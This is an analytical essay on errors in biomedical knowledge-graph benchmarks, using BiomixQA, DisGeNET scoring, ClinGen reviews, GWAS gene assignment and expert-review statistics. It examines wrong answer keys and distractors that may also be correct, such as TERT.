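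The version number alone is not enough to identify the data. NLM has deleted versions 31, 40, 41 and 42, and the final file is an update of version 43, but Huang and colleagues' copy from July 2022 is also labelled version 43. Anyone tracing a BiomixQA statement back to its sentence would therefore also need the download date. Researchers have continued to use the database. *A knowledge graph–driven literature-based discovery framework for drug repurposing in aplastic anaemia*, for instance, takes its triples from a copy dated May 2024.

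Language models can now extract the triples, with promising results. But producing reliable triples with standardised names at scale is still a significant challenge, according to *Remembering Thomas C. Rindflesch* (Kilicoglu, Fiszman and colleagues, 2026), an obituary of SemRep's creator. The largest attempt is probably *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to process 10 million PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2023. A separate tool finds the names of genes, diseases and chemicals, and the language model then extracts the relations from each abstract several times. A triple's confidence score is the share of runs in which it appears, and the system drops triples that score below 0.6. After merging duplicates, the graph has 2.97 million triples.

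Two experts rated 2,767 of the extracted triples, and each judged more than 86% to be valid. In a larger sample, GPT-4.1 accepted 85% and DeepSeek-v3 accepted 88%. These figures are much higher than SemRep's 0.69, but the tests differ. Here, "likely correct" counted as valid and recall was not measured. The raters also compared each triple with its abstract, so a triple that accurately repeated a false claim passed.

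The confidence score has a similar weakness. It goes up when a second article repeats a triple. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 0.7 and 0.9 combine to 0.97, which is 1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.9). That formula is right for independent pieces of evidence, but two articles from one laboratory are not independent, and neither are two readings by the same model. The system also keeps only one relation for each pair of concepts, so if a drug treats a condition in some patients and causes it in others, the system drops one of the two triples.

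MedKGent's data end in 2023, a few months before SemMedDB's, so it does not bring the record up to date. Other models do not simply confirm its methods. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* compares graphs that several language models built from the same cancer immunology papers, and mainly finds that the graphs are inconsistent. It proposes keeping only links that two, three or four models agree on, which reduces coverage. *GraphMERT* (2025) uses a small trained model to propose the words for the end of each triple and allows a large one only to combine them, but only 68.8% of its triples were judged valid.

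A check against full articles can be stricter than a check against abstracts. In *SenescenceBioKG reveals full-text-supported biomaterial design, mechanisms, and regeneration patterns*, which covers materials for repairing aged tissue, the full text supported 1,868 of 3,403 relations and led to the rejection of 1,202. The remaining 333, about one in ten, were unclear, and a True/False question has no option for such cases. The support rate was 90% for "responds to" but between 30% and 38% for "promotes", "modulates" and two other verbs. Part of that gap comes from stricter evidence requirements for some relations and extra audits of doubtful ones, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other graphs.

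### DisGeNET's mixed evidence

The gene questions depend more on what counts as evidence than on reading sentences correctly. DisGeNET's curated associations come from databases whose staff have read the studies, such as ClinGen and UniProt. Animal associations come from mouse and rat databases, where the disease is a model of the human one. Inferred associations include those from the GWAS Catalog, where the gene is inferred from a variant. Text-mined associations come from software that, like SemRep, searches abstracts for relations.

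The text-mined part is by far the largest. Version 7, from 2020, had about 1.13 million gene–disease associations, of which about 84,000, or 7%, were in the curated set. Each association has a score between 0 and 1, which in that version was a sum of four parts:

score = C + M + I + L

C is 0.3 for one curated source, 0.5 for two and 0.6 for three or more. M adds 0.2 if there is an animal model, and I adds 0.1 if there is inferred evidence. L adds 0.01 for each text-mined article, up to 0.1. A gene that appears in hundreds of abstracts but in no other source therefore scores 0.1, and a builder who requires a score of at least 0.3 removes it.

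However, the same cut-off keeps a gene with an animal model and a GWAS hit (0.2 + 0.1), even if no curator has accepted a link in people. The score also rises with the number of sources, even when several curated databases rely on the same paper. It is therefore a reasonable guide to how widely a link has been recorded, but a much weaker guide to whether the link is true.

DisGeNET's records have become harder for outsiders to check. The company MedBioinformatics Solutions now distributes the database under licence, with a more limited free plan for academic users. Older free copies such as version 7 remain in use, and a question set built from one may include associations that have changed in the current version.

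### When experts re-examine the evidence

Expert panels have found that some published gene–disease links are not well established. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health, assesses whether variants in a gene cause a given disease. Curators award up to 12 points for genetic evidence, such as patients with damaging variants or families in which the variant and the disease occur together, and up to 6 points for laboratory evidence. They can label a link with 12 or more points "strong", or "definitive" once the finding has been repeated over several years. Links with fewer points are labelled "moderate" or "limited". If other evidence contradicts the link, the panel can label it "disputed" or "refuted".

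In 2018 a ClinGen panel published its review of 21 genes that laboratories were testing in patients with Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder of heart rhythm that can cause sudden death. Only SCN5A had definitive evidence of causing the disease. The curators first rated the evidence for the other 20 as limited, and the clinical experts then changed all 20 to disputed. In many of the original studies, researchers had screened a likely gene in a few patients and found a rare variant. Large DNA databases of the general population later showed that some of these variants are too common to cause such a rare disease.

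In 2020, a second panel reported on long-QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to recharge between beats. Of the 17 genes it assessed, three (KCNQ1, KCNH2 and SCN5A) had definitive evidence for the typical form. Four more had strong or definitive evidence for a form with unusual features, such as onset in early childhood, and one had moderate evidence. The evidence for the remaining nine was limited or disputed.

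These proportions should not be applied to DisGeNET as a whole, because the panels examined two conditions in which many claims came from small early studies, and they required proof of cause, a higher standard than association. But for these conditions, the proportions show that misreading papers is a minor part of the problem. Even if a program correctly extracted "CACNB2, associated with, Brugada syndrome" from the original paper, CACNB2 would still be one of the 20 disputed genes.

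It is unclear whether the answer key should mark that statement true or false. A researcher who remembers the 2018 review would choose False, while someone who takes "associated with" to mean "linked in a published study" would choose True. KCNJ2 is even less clear-cut. It is one of the nine weak genes for long-QT syndrome, but it is an established cause of Andersen–Tawil syndrome, which doctors used to count as type 7 of long-QT syndrome. DisGeNET can show ClinGen's label next to an association, but a triple has no field for it. Unless the builder filters by label beforehand, the expert reviewers have to know about the dispute.

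### A GWAS hit is a region, not a gene

A GWAS tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, so researchers usually require a P-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The result is a position on a chromosome rather than a gene.

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together (linkage disequilibrium). If one variant in a stretch affects the disease, the others will show an association too. The variant with the lowest P-value may only be a neighbour of the one that affects the disease, and the stretch may contain several genes. About nine in ten hits lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Many probably act by raising or lowering the activity of a gene that may be some distance away.

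The usual shortcut is to name the nearest gene, or the one the study's authors thought most likely. This is often right, but obesity is a well-known exception. The common variants most strongly associated with body weight lie inside the gene FTO, and for years researchers treated FTO as the obesity gene. They later found in laboratory work that the DNA in this part of FTO controls two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away. Databases that assign variants to genes by position still link FTO to obesity.

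Some of the multiple-choice answer keys in BiomixQA probably have the same problem. One gives HLA-B as the gene that psoriasis shares with myelodysplastic syndrome. HLA-B is in a region of chromosome 6 with unusually strong linkage disequilibrium, and the best-established genetic risk factor for psoriasis is a version of its neighbour HLA-C. Finer analyses have found some effect at HLA-B too, but a well-informed reader might look for HLA-C among the options. Another key links pancreatic carcinoma to CLPTM1L, which is next to TERT on chromosome 5. Geneticists often report the two as a single region because the statistics alone cannot separate them.

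The P-values that SPOKE stores on its GWAS edges measure how strongly the variant is associated with the disease, not how likely the named gene is to be responsible. An edge to the wrong gene can therefore have a P-value as small as 10⁻⁵⁰.

Researchers can identify the gene involved more reliably by testing whether the variant also changes a gene's activity in the relevant tissue, looking for rare damaging variants in the same gene, or editing the DNA in cells. A benchmark builder could restrict questions to genes with such support, but would lose most of the list.

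### How MONDO's answers change

MONDO combines existing vocabularies rather than extracting facts from sentences. Its sources include OMIM, Orphanet (a catalogue of rare diseases), the Disease Ontology and the cancer terms of the US National Cancer Institute, which often name the same disease differently or define its boundaries differently. MONDO's builders used an algorithm to estimate which terms mean the same disease and which are subtypes of another, and curators review and correct the result in regular releases. If two terms are merged by mistake, the combined node receives the genes of both diseases, and any question built on it may have the wrong answer key.

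Most statements of the form "X is a kind of Y" are reliable, but medicine sometimes changes its categories. In 2016 an international group of pathologists renamed a thyroid tumour, the non-invasive encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma, dropping the word "carcinoma" because the tumour hardly ever spreads. The statement "this tumour is a kind of thyroid cancer" became false under the new classification.

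Two classifications in use at the same time can also disagree. The World Health Organization listed stroke under diseases of the circulatory system in the tenth edition of its International Classification of Diseases and moved it to diseases of the nervous system in the eleventh. MONDO allows a disease to have several parents, so stroke can be placed under both. A question writer who reverses or swaps categories to create false statements has to check all of the disease's parents and should record the release used.

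An ontology can also preserve a claim that experts have since disputed. OMIM numbers the subtypes of Brugada syndrome by gene and assigns Brugada syndrome 4 to CACNB2. MONDO adopted these subtypes, so "Brugada syndrome 4 is a kind of Brugada syndrome" is true as a matter of classification, whether or not variants in CACNB2 cause the disease.

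## What does expert review remove, and what can it miss?

Expert review is a benchmark builder's last chance to catch a wrong record before it becomes an answer key. Soman and colleagues describe this step for KG-RAG in half a sentence, saying that domain experts reviewed the true/false and multiple-choice questions "to remove any false positives". Their abstract calls both sets "human curated", which is generous because the questions came from databases and people then checked them.

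The main text does not state the number of reviewers, their fields, how often they agreed, what evidence they required or how many questions they deleted. The supplement may include these details.

The first version of *Biomedical knowledge graph-enhanced prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2023) used 322 true/false and 306 multiple-choice questions and did not mention expert review. The journal version used 311 and 306. If the experts reviewed the questions between the two versions, they removed about 3% of the true/false questions and none of the multiple-choice questions, unless they replaced the ones they rejected. They may instead have finished before the first version, in which case the eleven true/false questions were dropped for some other reason, such as duplication.

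Deleting eleven questions can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. In the first version, Llama-2-13b scored 0.86 on the true/false questions without retrieval, which is about 277 of 322. If it had missed all eleven deleted questions, the same 277 correct answers would now give 277/311, or 0.89. That is the largest rise the deletions alone could produce.

### A review that outsiders can check

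Outsiders can judge a review when they know who did it, what rules the reviewers followed and how often they disagreed. Ideally, at least two reviewers assess each item without seeing each other's decisions, apply written criteria and cite a source for every verdict. The builder publishes the rate of agreement and explains who settles disputes. ClinGen's gene panels come close to this. They cite papers for the points they award, and several teams assessed the long-QT genes without seeing each other's results.

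Builders of biomedical question sets and graphs have adopted parts of this procedure. DrugReX used two experts, with a third to settle disagreements. Before the review, Huang and colleagues put the relations into a standard form so that the experts would not interpret ambiguous wording differently. The experts then judged at least 100 examples of each relation type, which is enough to tell a good relation type from a bad one but not to estimate the error rate precisely. If 80 of 100 examples are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

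Patel, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *MedDiscover*, took more care over sources. Their expert-curated set has 30 questions from ten papers on metabolic diseases, and readers can trace each reference answer to its source. But 30 questions are very few, and the comparison between systems uses only the 20 for which the team had an answer from every system, so a single question is worth five percentage points.

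The errors that expert review catches also depend on what the reviewers are asked to check. Yan and colleagues generated PrimeKGQA, a large question set, from a knowledge graph. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, lists three criteria for the domain experts: whether the question is grammatical, whether it fits its answer, and whether it matches the graph query. If the graph linked CACNB2 to Brugada syndrome, a link that ClinGen's experts have disputed, a well-written question about that link would meet all three criteria, because none of them requires checking the graph against the evidence.

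### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading, because two people who keep nearly everything will mostly agree even if neither of them reads the questions. Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 100 statements and each delete ten:

| | B keeps | B deletes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 84 | 6 |
| A deletes | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 statements. If each had deleted ten at random, however, both would have kept a given statement 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have deleted it 1% of the time, so they would have agreed on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

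κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

That is rather weak agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the PrimeKGQA raters scored even lower on Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more raters. Kappa also tends to be low when one verdict is rare, as deletions usually are, so builders should publish the verdict counts with it.

The counts also give an estimate of how many false statements both reviewers missed, by a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate assumes that every deletion was right and that A and B worked independently. B found four of the ten false statements that A found, which suggests that B catches about 40% of all false statements. If B's ten deletions are 40% of the total, there were 25 false statements. The reviewers found 16 between them, so nine would remain among the 84 statements that both kept.

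The number of errors left after review is probably higher than an estimate based on reviewer overlap. Reviewers with similar training tend to catch the same well-known errors and miss the same obscure ones, so their findings overlap more than those of independent reviewers would.

### How many false items stay in

The share of errors left after a review depends on two quantities. Let e be the share of items that are false before the review, and s the share of those that the reviewers catch and delete. Then

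remaining error = e(1 − s) / (1 − es)

Of 1,000 statements built from randomly drawn SemMedDB triples, about 310 would be false if e = 0.31, the error rate from the more lenient SemRep test. If the reviewers catch 90% of these, they delete 279 and leave 31, so about 4% of the remaining 721 statements are false. The table gives the result for other values.

| False before review | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 90% |
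|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 31% | 18.3% | 11.9% | 4.3% |
| 45% (SemRep, strict scoring) | 29.0% | 19.7% | 7.6% |

The formula holds only if reviewers never delete a true statement. Deleting true statements changes the difficulty of the test but hardly changes the error rate. If the reviewers in the example also threw out a tenth of the true statements, the remaining error would rise from 4.3% to 4.8%.

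The number of items reviewers deleted isn't enough to work out how good the review was. The share deleted is e × s, the share of questions that were false at the start times the share of those that reviewers caught. If Soman and colleagues' experts did delete the eleven true/false questions, they removed 11/322, or 3.4%. Reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would delete about that share if 4% of the questions were false at the start, and so would reviewers who caught a third of the errors if 10% were false. SemRep's 31% error rate applies at most to the SemMedDB statements, so the starting rate for the whole set was probably well below 31%, but it is hard to be more exact.

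Errors in the answer key also limit how well a model can score. If 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 96%. The best true/false result in the first version of the KG-RAG paper was 0.93, for GPT-3.5-Turbo with retrieval. If 4% of the keys were wrong there, they could account for more than half of the model's apparent mistakes. Wrong keys could also raise the score, if the model retrieved the same wrong record and got credit for repeating it.

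### What a clean sample proves

A set with thousands of questions is too large for people to read in full, so builders check a sample. If a share p of the items is false, a random sample of n items contains no false ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% for p = 0.049 and n = 60. Finding no errors in a random sample of 60 therefore rules out error rates above about 5% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones.

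If reviewers check n items and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. The limit is almost 10% after 30 error-free questions, and showing that fewer than 1% of items are wrong takes about 300 error-free questions. For a small set, it makes more sense to review every question, because an error-free sample of 60 from a set of 311 could still miss 13 false ones.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every false item. If they catch only 70% of them, the error rate could be as high as 7%, not 5%, even when they find no errors in a sample of 60. If only 20 of those 60 items came from SemMedDB, the source that most needs checking, the error rate among the set's SemMedDB items could still be as high as 14%.

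### An audit of 16 question sets

Sampling can also expose problems in sets that researchers have used for years. Before making their own question set, Zhang and colleagues examined 16 published sets built on knowledge graphs. None is biomedical. Most draw on general graphs such as Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata, and one is about films. The team sampled more than 1,000 question–answer pairs: 300 from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team does not report an agreement rate in its description of the protocol.

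On average, the annotators judged only 57% of the pairs correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49% for CWQ. These two sets matter most because about 30 papers published between 2023 and 2025 report tests on one or both.

Some of the failed questions have wrong answer keys. WebQSP, for example, gives 2005 as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others have outdated keys, such as the one that names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, an office he left in 2016. Others have keys that list only one of many valid answers. In one set, the only accepted answer to which American actress is known for a film in which she also starred is Lindsay Lohan. The annotators also marked down vague and badly written questions, so the 43% failure rate isn't comparable to SemRep's error rate, which measures only false relations. Biomedical sets may have fewer outdated keys, because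 gene links change more slowly than facts about who holds office, but questions with several valid answers are just as common there.

Even careful auditors miss errors. WebQSP gives 1984, the year Michael Jordan first joined the NBA, as the year he returned to it. Zhang and colleagues correct this to 1995, but Jordan retired again and made a second comeback in 2001, so the corrected answer is incomplete.

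The figures contain a few errors. MetaQA, the set about films, has 20% correct answers in the table and 25% in the text. The table on the poster that Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS also has 20%, so that is probably the right number. The 15 rows of the table, one of which combines two versions of a set, average 56%, not the stated 57%. FreebaseQA's 98.67% is impossible with 60 questions, since 59 correct answers would make 98.33%. None of these errors undermines the main finding, and with only 60 questions, MetaQA's true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32% anyway.

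The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' own set, KGQAGen-10k, deserves more caution. Using the same protocol, they accepted 289 of 300 questions, or 96%. Allowing only for sampling error, probably 2% to 6.5% of the whole set, or about 200 to 700 questions, is faulty. But the team was grading its own work, and the annotators presumably knew which set they were looking at. The team could have avoided this by mixing the new questions with old ones and hiding their sources. The difference in accuracy also partly reflects age. KGQAGen-10k uses a copy of Wikidata from April 2025, so its answers had little time to go out of date, whereas most of the older sets date from 2016 to 2022 and many rely on Freebase, which nobody has maintained since 2016.

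The new set will also age, but each question comes with a graph query, so Zhang and colleagues can rerun the queries on a newer copy of Wikidata and find the answers that have changed. A builder who keeps the record identifier and download date for each question could do something similar with DisGeNET or MONDO.

### What reviewers of true statements overlook

Reviewers told to remove false positives concentrate on statements that the answer key marks as true, so they can miss true statements that it marks as false. This error can occur when a builder swaps another gene into a statement to make it false, because the new statement may also be true. Checking for this requires a literature search on the new gene, which these reviewers have no particular reason to do.

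When experts review only the statements marked true, the errors among those marked false can outnumber the ones the reviewers miss. In a hypothetical set of 600 statements, half are marked true and half false. Of the 300 marked true, 93 (31%) are wrong, and the reviewers delete 84 of those, leaving nine. If 5% of the 300 marked false are in fact true, that half contains 15 wrong labels. Distractors in multiple-choice questions have the same weakness. For example, a question that asks which gene is linked to two diseases may include a second gene that fits both.

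No specialist knows the genetics of every disease in the KG-RAG questions, which cover uveal melanoma, duodenal ulcer, epilepsy, psoriasis and many others. Outside their own field, experts who don't look a claim up tend to judge it by whether it sounds familiar. They are likely to accept a famous but doubtful link, such as the one between obesity and the gene FTO, and to reject a true one they have never come across.

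Rejections of that kind make the test easier overall. Suppose, for illustration, that a set has 60 questions about well-known facts and 40 about obscure ones, all with correct answer keys. A model without retrieval answers 95% of the well-known questions and 55% of the obscure ones correctly, for an overall score of 79%. With retrieval, it answers 95% and 90% correctly, for an overall score of 93%. Reviewers then delete half of the obscure questions because they don't recognise the facts. The model now scores 85% without retrieval and 94% with it, so the measured benefit of retrieval falls from 14 points to 9, although neither system has changed.

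FreebaseQA shows why well-known facts make a weak test of retrieval. It has by far the cleanest answer keys in the audit, but when Zhang and colleagues gave its questions to GPT-4o without the graph, the model still got 90% right. Expert review did not cause this, since the questions came from public trivia collections and were simple from the start. But a biomedical set that loses its obscure questions also becomes easier to answer without retrieval.

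When a claim is true only under certain conditions, reviewers who can only keep or delete questions also have to choose between a misleading question and no question. For instance, the claim that KCNJ2 causes long-QT syndrome depends on classifying the syndrome it causes as a type of long-QT syndrome, as doctors once did. A reviewer who could edit the question could add that condition.

### Language models as reviewers

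Much of what expert review misses is due to lack of time. At ten minutes a question, checking the 617 KG-RAG questions against the literature would take one person about 100 hours, and two independent reviewers about 200 hours in total. A language model with a search tool could look for evidence on every item, including the false statements and distractors that people tend to skip, and quote the sentence that supports or contradicts each one. It could also compare a triple with its source sentence, which is much easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

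Huang and colleagues started DrugReX from more than 100 million relations, far too many for people to read, so experts judged some and a model trained on their judgements filtered the rest. The model also made mistakes, but Huang and colleagues could measure them against the expert labels.

Similar acceptance rates are weaker evidence that a model can replace an expert than agreement on individual items. Domain experts checked a sample of triples from MedKGent, language models checked a larger sample, and both accepted roughly 86%. Two reviewers who each accept 86% at random would agree on 76% of the items, and they could reject entirely different ones. Only a table like the one for reviewers A and B, with both sets of verdicts on the same items, would show whether the experts and models agree.

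The automatic checks for KGQAGen-10k let errors in Wikidata through. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini in scoring, to decide whether an answer worded differently from the key meant the same thing. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47% to 57%. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

The larger of the two question sets in MedDiscover also relies on an automatic filter. Patel and colleagues screened its approximately 600 synthetic questions for retrievability, meaning whether the system can find the passage that a question came from. This is a sensible way to remove questions that the collection of papers can't answer, but it doesn't test whether the source paper is right, and it may favour questions that suit the search method.

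Sending experts only the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the key saves effort and finds wrong keys quickly, but it also biases the test in that model's favour. Suppose 40 of 1,000 keys are wrong. The model disagrees with 30 of them and shares the mistake in the other ten, and it answers 900 of the 960 sound questions correctly. It scores 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. After the experts delete the 30 bad questions they were shown, its score rises to 910 out of 970, or almost 94%. The ten wrong keys that remain all count in the model's favour, while a model that gave the right answers would be marked wrong on all ten. Experts can reduce this bias by also reading a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree.

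A reviewing model that answers from memory may delete questions because it doesn't recognise the facts in them, as an expert outside their field might. This is more serious with a model because the test is supposed to measure what models know, and if the reviewer does this, the remaining questions will favour any model with similar training data. Builders can guard against this by requiring a quoted source for each deletion and using a reviewing model from a different developer than the models being tested.

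Builders can also measure s, the share of false statements that reviewers delete, by planting statements known to be false among the real ones and counting how many the human or automated reviewers delete. If they catch 15 of 20, s is about 0.75, although with so few planted statements the true value could be from 0.53 to 0.89. The planted statements have to be as plausible as real errors. Any reviewer would delete "aspirin causes Down syndrome", but "CACNB2 is an established cause of Brugada syndrome" would show whether they had read the 2018 review.

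## Are the wrong options really wrong?

In the KG-RAG set, a database record supports the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The four distractors are usually counted as wrong only because no such record exists for them, which is much weaker evidence.

### What a missing record means

Some databases can be read under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as false. For example, a passenger whose name is not on an airline's booking list has no seat. Biomedical databases need the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact may still be true. A gene may have no recorded link to a disease because researchers looked and found none, because nobody has looked, or because a published link has not yet been added, and the database does not show which.

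A program that draws distractors from genes with no recorded link treats each missing record as proof that no link exists. Readers can't tell from the finished question where this assumption is false, and a model that picks a true but unrecorded option loses the point.

Let p be the probability that a distractor is a correct answer that the database lacks. If the four distractors are independent, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁴, so a five-option question has at least one more correct answer with probability

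1 − (1 − p)⁴

This also limits the score. A model that identifies every correct option and picks one of them at random will, on average, match the key on a fraction (1 − (1 − p)⁵) / (5p) of the questions.

| p | Questions with a second correct answer | Expected score of a model that knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 82% |

If each distractor in BiomixQA had a 5% chance of being correct (p = 0.05), about 57 of the 306 multiple-choice questions would have a second correct answer. A 5% chance may seem high, because a distractor has to fit two diseases to be correct. If a random gene had a 5% chance of an unrecorded link to each disease, and the two chances were independent, it would fit both only 0.25% of the time, and about 1% of the questions would have a second correct answer.

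But the distractors are not random genes. In the question file on Hugging Face, ABO, PSCA and TERT, three of the distractors in the first question, are each the correct answer to other questions. TERT is a distractor in seven of the first 100 questions. Genes with many known disease links probably have more unrecorded ones, and a single such gene among the four distractors can spoil a question. Researchers have linked the region around TERT to at least 11 cancers (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Genome-Wide Association Study Identified Novel Genetic Susceptibility Loci for Oral Cancer*).

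### TERT as a wrong answer

The first question, about head and neck cancer and uveal melanoma, has CACNA2D1 as the correct answer and TERT as a wrong option, but there is also published evidence for TERT.

*A GWAS in uveal melanoma identifies risk polymorphisms in the CLPTM1L locus* (Mobuchon, Battistella and colleagues, 2017) compared 259 patients with 401 people without the disease at 866,782 variants. The strongest signal came from a short region of chromosome 5 that contains the neighboring genes TERT and CLPTM1L. The two leading variants showed the same association in another 276 patients and 184 controls, and one of them had a combined P-value of 5 × 10⁻⁹, which passes the usual threshold for genome-wide significance. *GWAS meta-analysis provides new insights into uveal melanoma risk* (D'Mellow, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies with 5,839 patients and confirmed the association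 in this region with a P-value of about 10⁻¹⁶.

The same region is linked to mouth cancers, which are head and neck cancers. Nikkilä, Mäkitie and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Genetic Risk Variants Associated with Oral Tongue Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, compared 376 Finnish patients with about 407,000 people who had no record of cancer. One of their three significant signals was in this region, but the variant was not associated with oral tongue cancer in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Bau and colleagues studied 1,529 patients in Taiwan and found an association with a variant in TERT itself. The P-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ would be too high for a new discovery, but the result supports an earlier European finding for the same variant.

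There is also a good argument against TERT. A GWAS signal marks a region rather than a specific gene, and Mobuchon and colleagues thought CLPTM1L was the better candidate. They measured gene activity in tumours from two groups of patients (73 and 55). TERT was barely active in any of the tumours, and its activity did not vary with the risk variant. CLPTM1L was the only gene within the surrounding 500,000 DNA letters whose activity rose with the risk variant in both groups.

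D'Mellow and colleagues also favour CLPTM1L, but their data on gene activity in skin imply that more CLPTM1L activity goes with a lower risk of uveal melanoma. By contrast, Mobuchon and colleagues found more activity with the risk variant. The difference between skin and tumour tissue may explain the conflict. Activity in a grown tumour may also be a poor guide to what TERT did in the cells before they became cancerous. CLPTM1L is the better-supported gene for uveal melanoma, but the question is still open.

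Whether TERT is a correct answer therefore depends on what "associated" means:

- If it means that inherited variants in or near the gene go with both cancers, TERT qualifies, and so does CLPTM1L.
- If it means that the gene is the best candidate in its region, TERT probably fails for uveal melanoma.
- If it includes mutations that arise in the tumour, TERT has a claim again. Nikkilä and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found mutations in the TERT promoter, the DNA that helps to switch the gene on, in 21% of head and neck squamous cell carcinomas. Mobuchon and colleagues mention one uveal melanoma with such a mutation.
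- If it means that the source database has a record for both diseases, the answer is presumably CACNA2D1 alone.

The question does not define the word, so a model that answers TERT has not necessarily made a mistake about biology. The missing definition is not enough to show that the key is wrong or that TERT should replace it.

### Where does the CACNA2D1 answer come from?

CACNA2D1 encodes part of a calcium channel, a protein complex that lets calcium into cells. The question file has columns for the question, the five options and the correct answer, but not for the source. Soman and colleagues say the multiple-choice questions came from Monarch and ROBOKOP, which narrows the search but doesn't identify a study.

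Other public sources do not settle the matter. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information's gene page, *CACNA2D1 calcium voltage-gated channel auxiliary subunit alpha2delta 1*, lists eight studies from the GWAS Catalog, on conditions such as schizophrenia, fatty liver disease and childhood obesity. None is about uveal melanoma or head and neck cancer, though the list may be incomplete. CACNA2D1 is also missing from the nine regions that D'Mellow and colleagues report for uveal melanoma, and from the seven in *Meta-analysis of uveal melanoma genome-wide association studies identifies novel risk loci* (Mies, Tsao and colleagues, 2025).

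The record may come from a weak GWAS signal. The GWAS Catalog accepts associations with P-values up to 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times the usual threshold, and many signals of this strength are due to chance. Mies and colleagues took 44 signals that had fallen just short of the usual threshold in four studies of uveal melanoma, and tested each one in the other three studies. Only two replicated. If the link between CACNA2D1 and uveal melanoma is a signal of this kind, the key has weaker evidence than one of its distractors. But this is a guess, and outsiders can't check it without the record that Soman and colleagues used.

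### Two more questions

Another question asks which of TERT, ADGRV1, PHGDH, CACNA1D and TFAP2B is associated with lung small cell carcinoma and cervix carcinoma. The answer marked correct is ADGRV1, and TERT is again a distractor.

The evidence linking TERT to cervical cancer is reasonably good. *Genomic Risk Factors for Cervical Cancer*, a review, describes a variant with a significant signal in the UK Biobank that also appeared in Finnish data. The variant is close to CLPTM1L, and TERT lies about 50,000 DNA letters away. The review leaves open how the variant affects the disease. An older review, *Urinary Bladder Cancer Susceptibility Markers*, reports that a variant within TERT is associated with both cervical and lung cancer.

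However, that review refers to lung cancer in general, and small cell carcinoma is only one type. BiomixQA gives TERT as a correct answer for "lung carcinoma", but a gene linked to a wide category need not be linked to each subtype, since the link may come entirely from the others. *Association of GWAS-Identified Lung Cancer Susceptibility Loci with Survival Length* covers small cell carcinoma. Among 874 patients, those with one version of a variant in the TERT region had a 29% higher risk of death at any given time. This result concerns how long patients survive, not who gets the disease, so it supports TERT only if "associated" covers survival. The evidence that this distractor is actually correct is weaker than in the uveal melanoma question.

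It is just as unclear where the key, ADGRV1, came from. NCBI lists three GWAS for the gene, on bone mass, the side effects of antipsychotic drugs and childhood obesity. Mouse Genome Informatics, a database of mouse genetics that also lists human disease genes, does not link it to either cancer. Under the open-world assumption, these gaps do not show that the key is wrong, just as a gene's absence from a database does not show that it is a wrong answer.

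A question about Sjögren's syndrome and systemic scleroderma, two autoimmune diseases, has a more clearly faulty distractor. The marked answer is STAT4, but the options also include HLA-DQB1, where GWAS of both diseases have reported strong signals. HLA-DQB1 may not be the gene responsible, because neighbouring genes in that part of chromosome 6 are hard to tell apart. But it is the marked answer for other pairs of diseases in the set, such as oropharynx cancer and rheumatic heart disease, so by that standard this question probably has two correct answers. The set also includes a version with the two diseases in reverse order, which avoids the problem because none of its options is an HLA gene.

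These three questions are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate p. Two of them contain TERT, and the third stands out to anyone who knows the genetics of autoimmune disease. Estimating p would require drawing distractors at random and searching the literature on each. If a search on 100 distractors found five that fit both diseases, the true value of p could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, and between 6% and 38% of the questions would have a second correct answer.

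### One drug in the key, several in the pharmacy

Open questions have no distractors, but a correct answer can still be marked wrong if it is missing from the key. The drug questions that Joy and Su wrote to test BTE-RAG ask which drug "can be used" against a disease by acting on a given process. Any suitable drug would answer such a question, but each key contains only one.

Suppose that half of such questions have one suitable drug, a quarter have two and a quarter have four. A model that knows every suitable drug and names one at random would match the answer key on 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × ½ + 0.25 × ¼ of the questions, or about 69%. Because the model already knows all the suitable drugs, retrieval could raise that figure only by steering it towards the one in the key.

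The same question may even appear more than once with different answers marked correct. Joy and Su count 842 unique pairs of question and answer, so there may be fewer than 842 unique questions. If the source database lists the same disease and process for three statins, the template produces the same question three times, each with a different statin marked correct. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question could be right at most once in three. Merging the duplicates into one question with three accepted answers would take very little work.

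Scoring the answers by embedding similarity, as Joy and Su do, does not solve the problem. Two drugs with similar names may get similar embeddings whether or not they treat the same disease, and a suitable drug with an unrelated name may score low.

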